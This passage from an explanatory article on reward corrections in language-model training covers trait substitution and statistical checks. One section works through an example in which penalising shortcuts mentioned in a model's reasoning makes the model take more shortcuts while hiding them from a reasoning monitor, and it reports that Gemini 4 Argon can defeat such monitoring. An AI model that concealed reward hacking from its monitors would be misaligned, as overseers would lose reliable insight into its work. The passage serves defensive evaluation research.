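A second theorem shows that the problem goes away if the evaluation also includes responses from the policies trained with and without the correction. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in average quality and average trait levels, which anyone can calculate from the two sets of responses. The practical difficulty is in the theorem's assumptions.

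This approach assumes that the evaluator can measure true quality. In practice, the evaluator has to use a proxy, such as accuracy on questions with known answers or the verdict of a judge that training did not use. The list of unwanted traits also has to be complete, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their test can only rule out substitution among the traits it measures. The policies in the theorem are also the ideal end points of training, but a team will usually compare best-of-N or short training runs, which may stop before a displaced trait has moved far.

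With finite samples, a measured change is almost never exactly zero. Lamparth and colleagues recommend counting a change only if it exceeds a margin based on its standard error. They don't adjust the margin for the number of traits, because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution. With ten independent traits and 95 per cent intervals, a harmless correction would have about a 40 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. A team should therefore repeat the measurement on new prompts before abandoning a correction because of a single trait.

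### When a penalty teaches concealment

All of this assumes that the measurement of the penalised trait still works after training. If the measurement depends on something the model can stop showing, a penalty can undermine it. For example, a developer might look for shortcuts, such as code written only to pass the visible tests, by reading the reasoning the model writes before its answer. If the developer penalises every shortcut found this way, the model can avoid the penalty by taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

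The exponential tilt shows how such a penalty can make the behaviour look rarer while it becomes more common. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20 per cent of its responses, and its reasoning mentions the shortcut in 18 of those 20. Shortcuts earn 1 extra point, and the developer subtracts 2 points whenever the reasoning mentions one. At β = 3, training has these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
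| Shortcut, mentioned | 18% | 0.7% |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 2% | 33% |
| No shortcut | 80% | 66% |

A monitor that reads the reasoning would detect almost no shortcuts by the end, although the true rate had risen from 20 to 34 per cent. The starting covariance would not have predicted the rise either. Most shortcuts are mentioned in the reasoning at first, so on average shortcuts earn 0.8 points less than honest responses, and weak training would reduce them. The rise comes from unmentioned shortcuts, which are rare at first but keep their full reward. If the developer could instead detect shortcuts from the finished work and subtract the 2 points from all of them, the shortcut rate would fall to about 1 per cent.

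Google has a policy meant to prevent this. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, so that it can keep monitoring the model's reasoning. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive to, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks. In thezvi's view, practices like these do not seem to have weakened monitoring much so far, but monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure. A penalty on final answers could create such pressure if it also changed the reasoning, since the same parameters produce both.

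### A checklist for a claimed correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend several of the following checks to anyone who publishes a correction. The others follow from the cases above.

1. **Find out which responses the correction was fitted to.** They should come from the policy that will be trained, and the developer should have centred rewards and trait scores by prompt.
2. **Compare two optimised policies.** Run best-of-N or a short training run with the original reward and again with the edited one, using the same starting policy and settings, and score the responses that each produces.
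3. **Measure quality in more than one way.** At least one measure should require answers in the model's own words, since multiple-choice accuracy missed the damage from the length penalty.
4. **Name the other traits beforehand.** Include length, confidence and sycophancy, along with anything that correlates with the penalised trait in the starting policy's responses. Report the direction and size of each change.
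5. **Check the spread of the reward.** If the correction changed its standard deviation, rescale the edited reward to match the original and repeat the comparison. Otherwise a change in the strength of training may look like an effect of the correction.
6. **Try smaller versions of the correction.** If quality fell, this helps to show whether the penalty was too large or removed something useful.
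7. **Repeat the test from a different starting policy.** Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least two, from different model families, because the same edit can succeed with one and fail with another.
8. **Look for the behaviour where the penalty could not hide it.** For shortcuts, this means inspecting the finished work as well as the reasoning. For agreement with a user's mistake, it means having people read a sample of replies that the detector passed.
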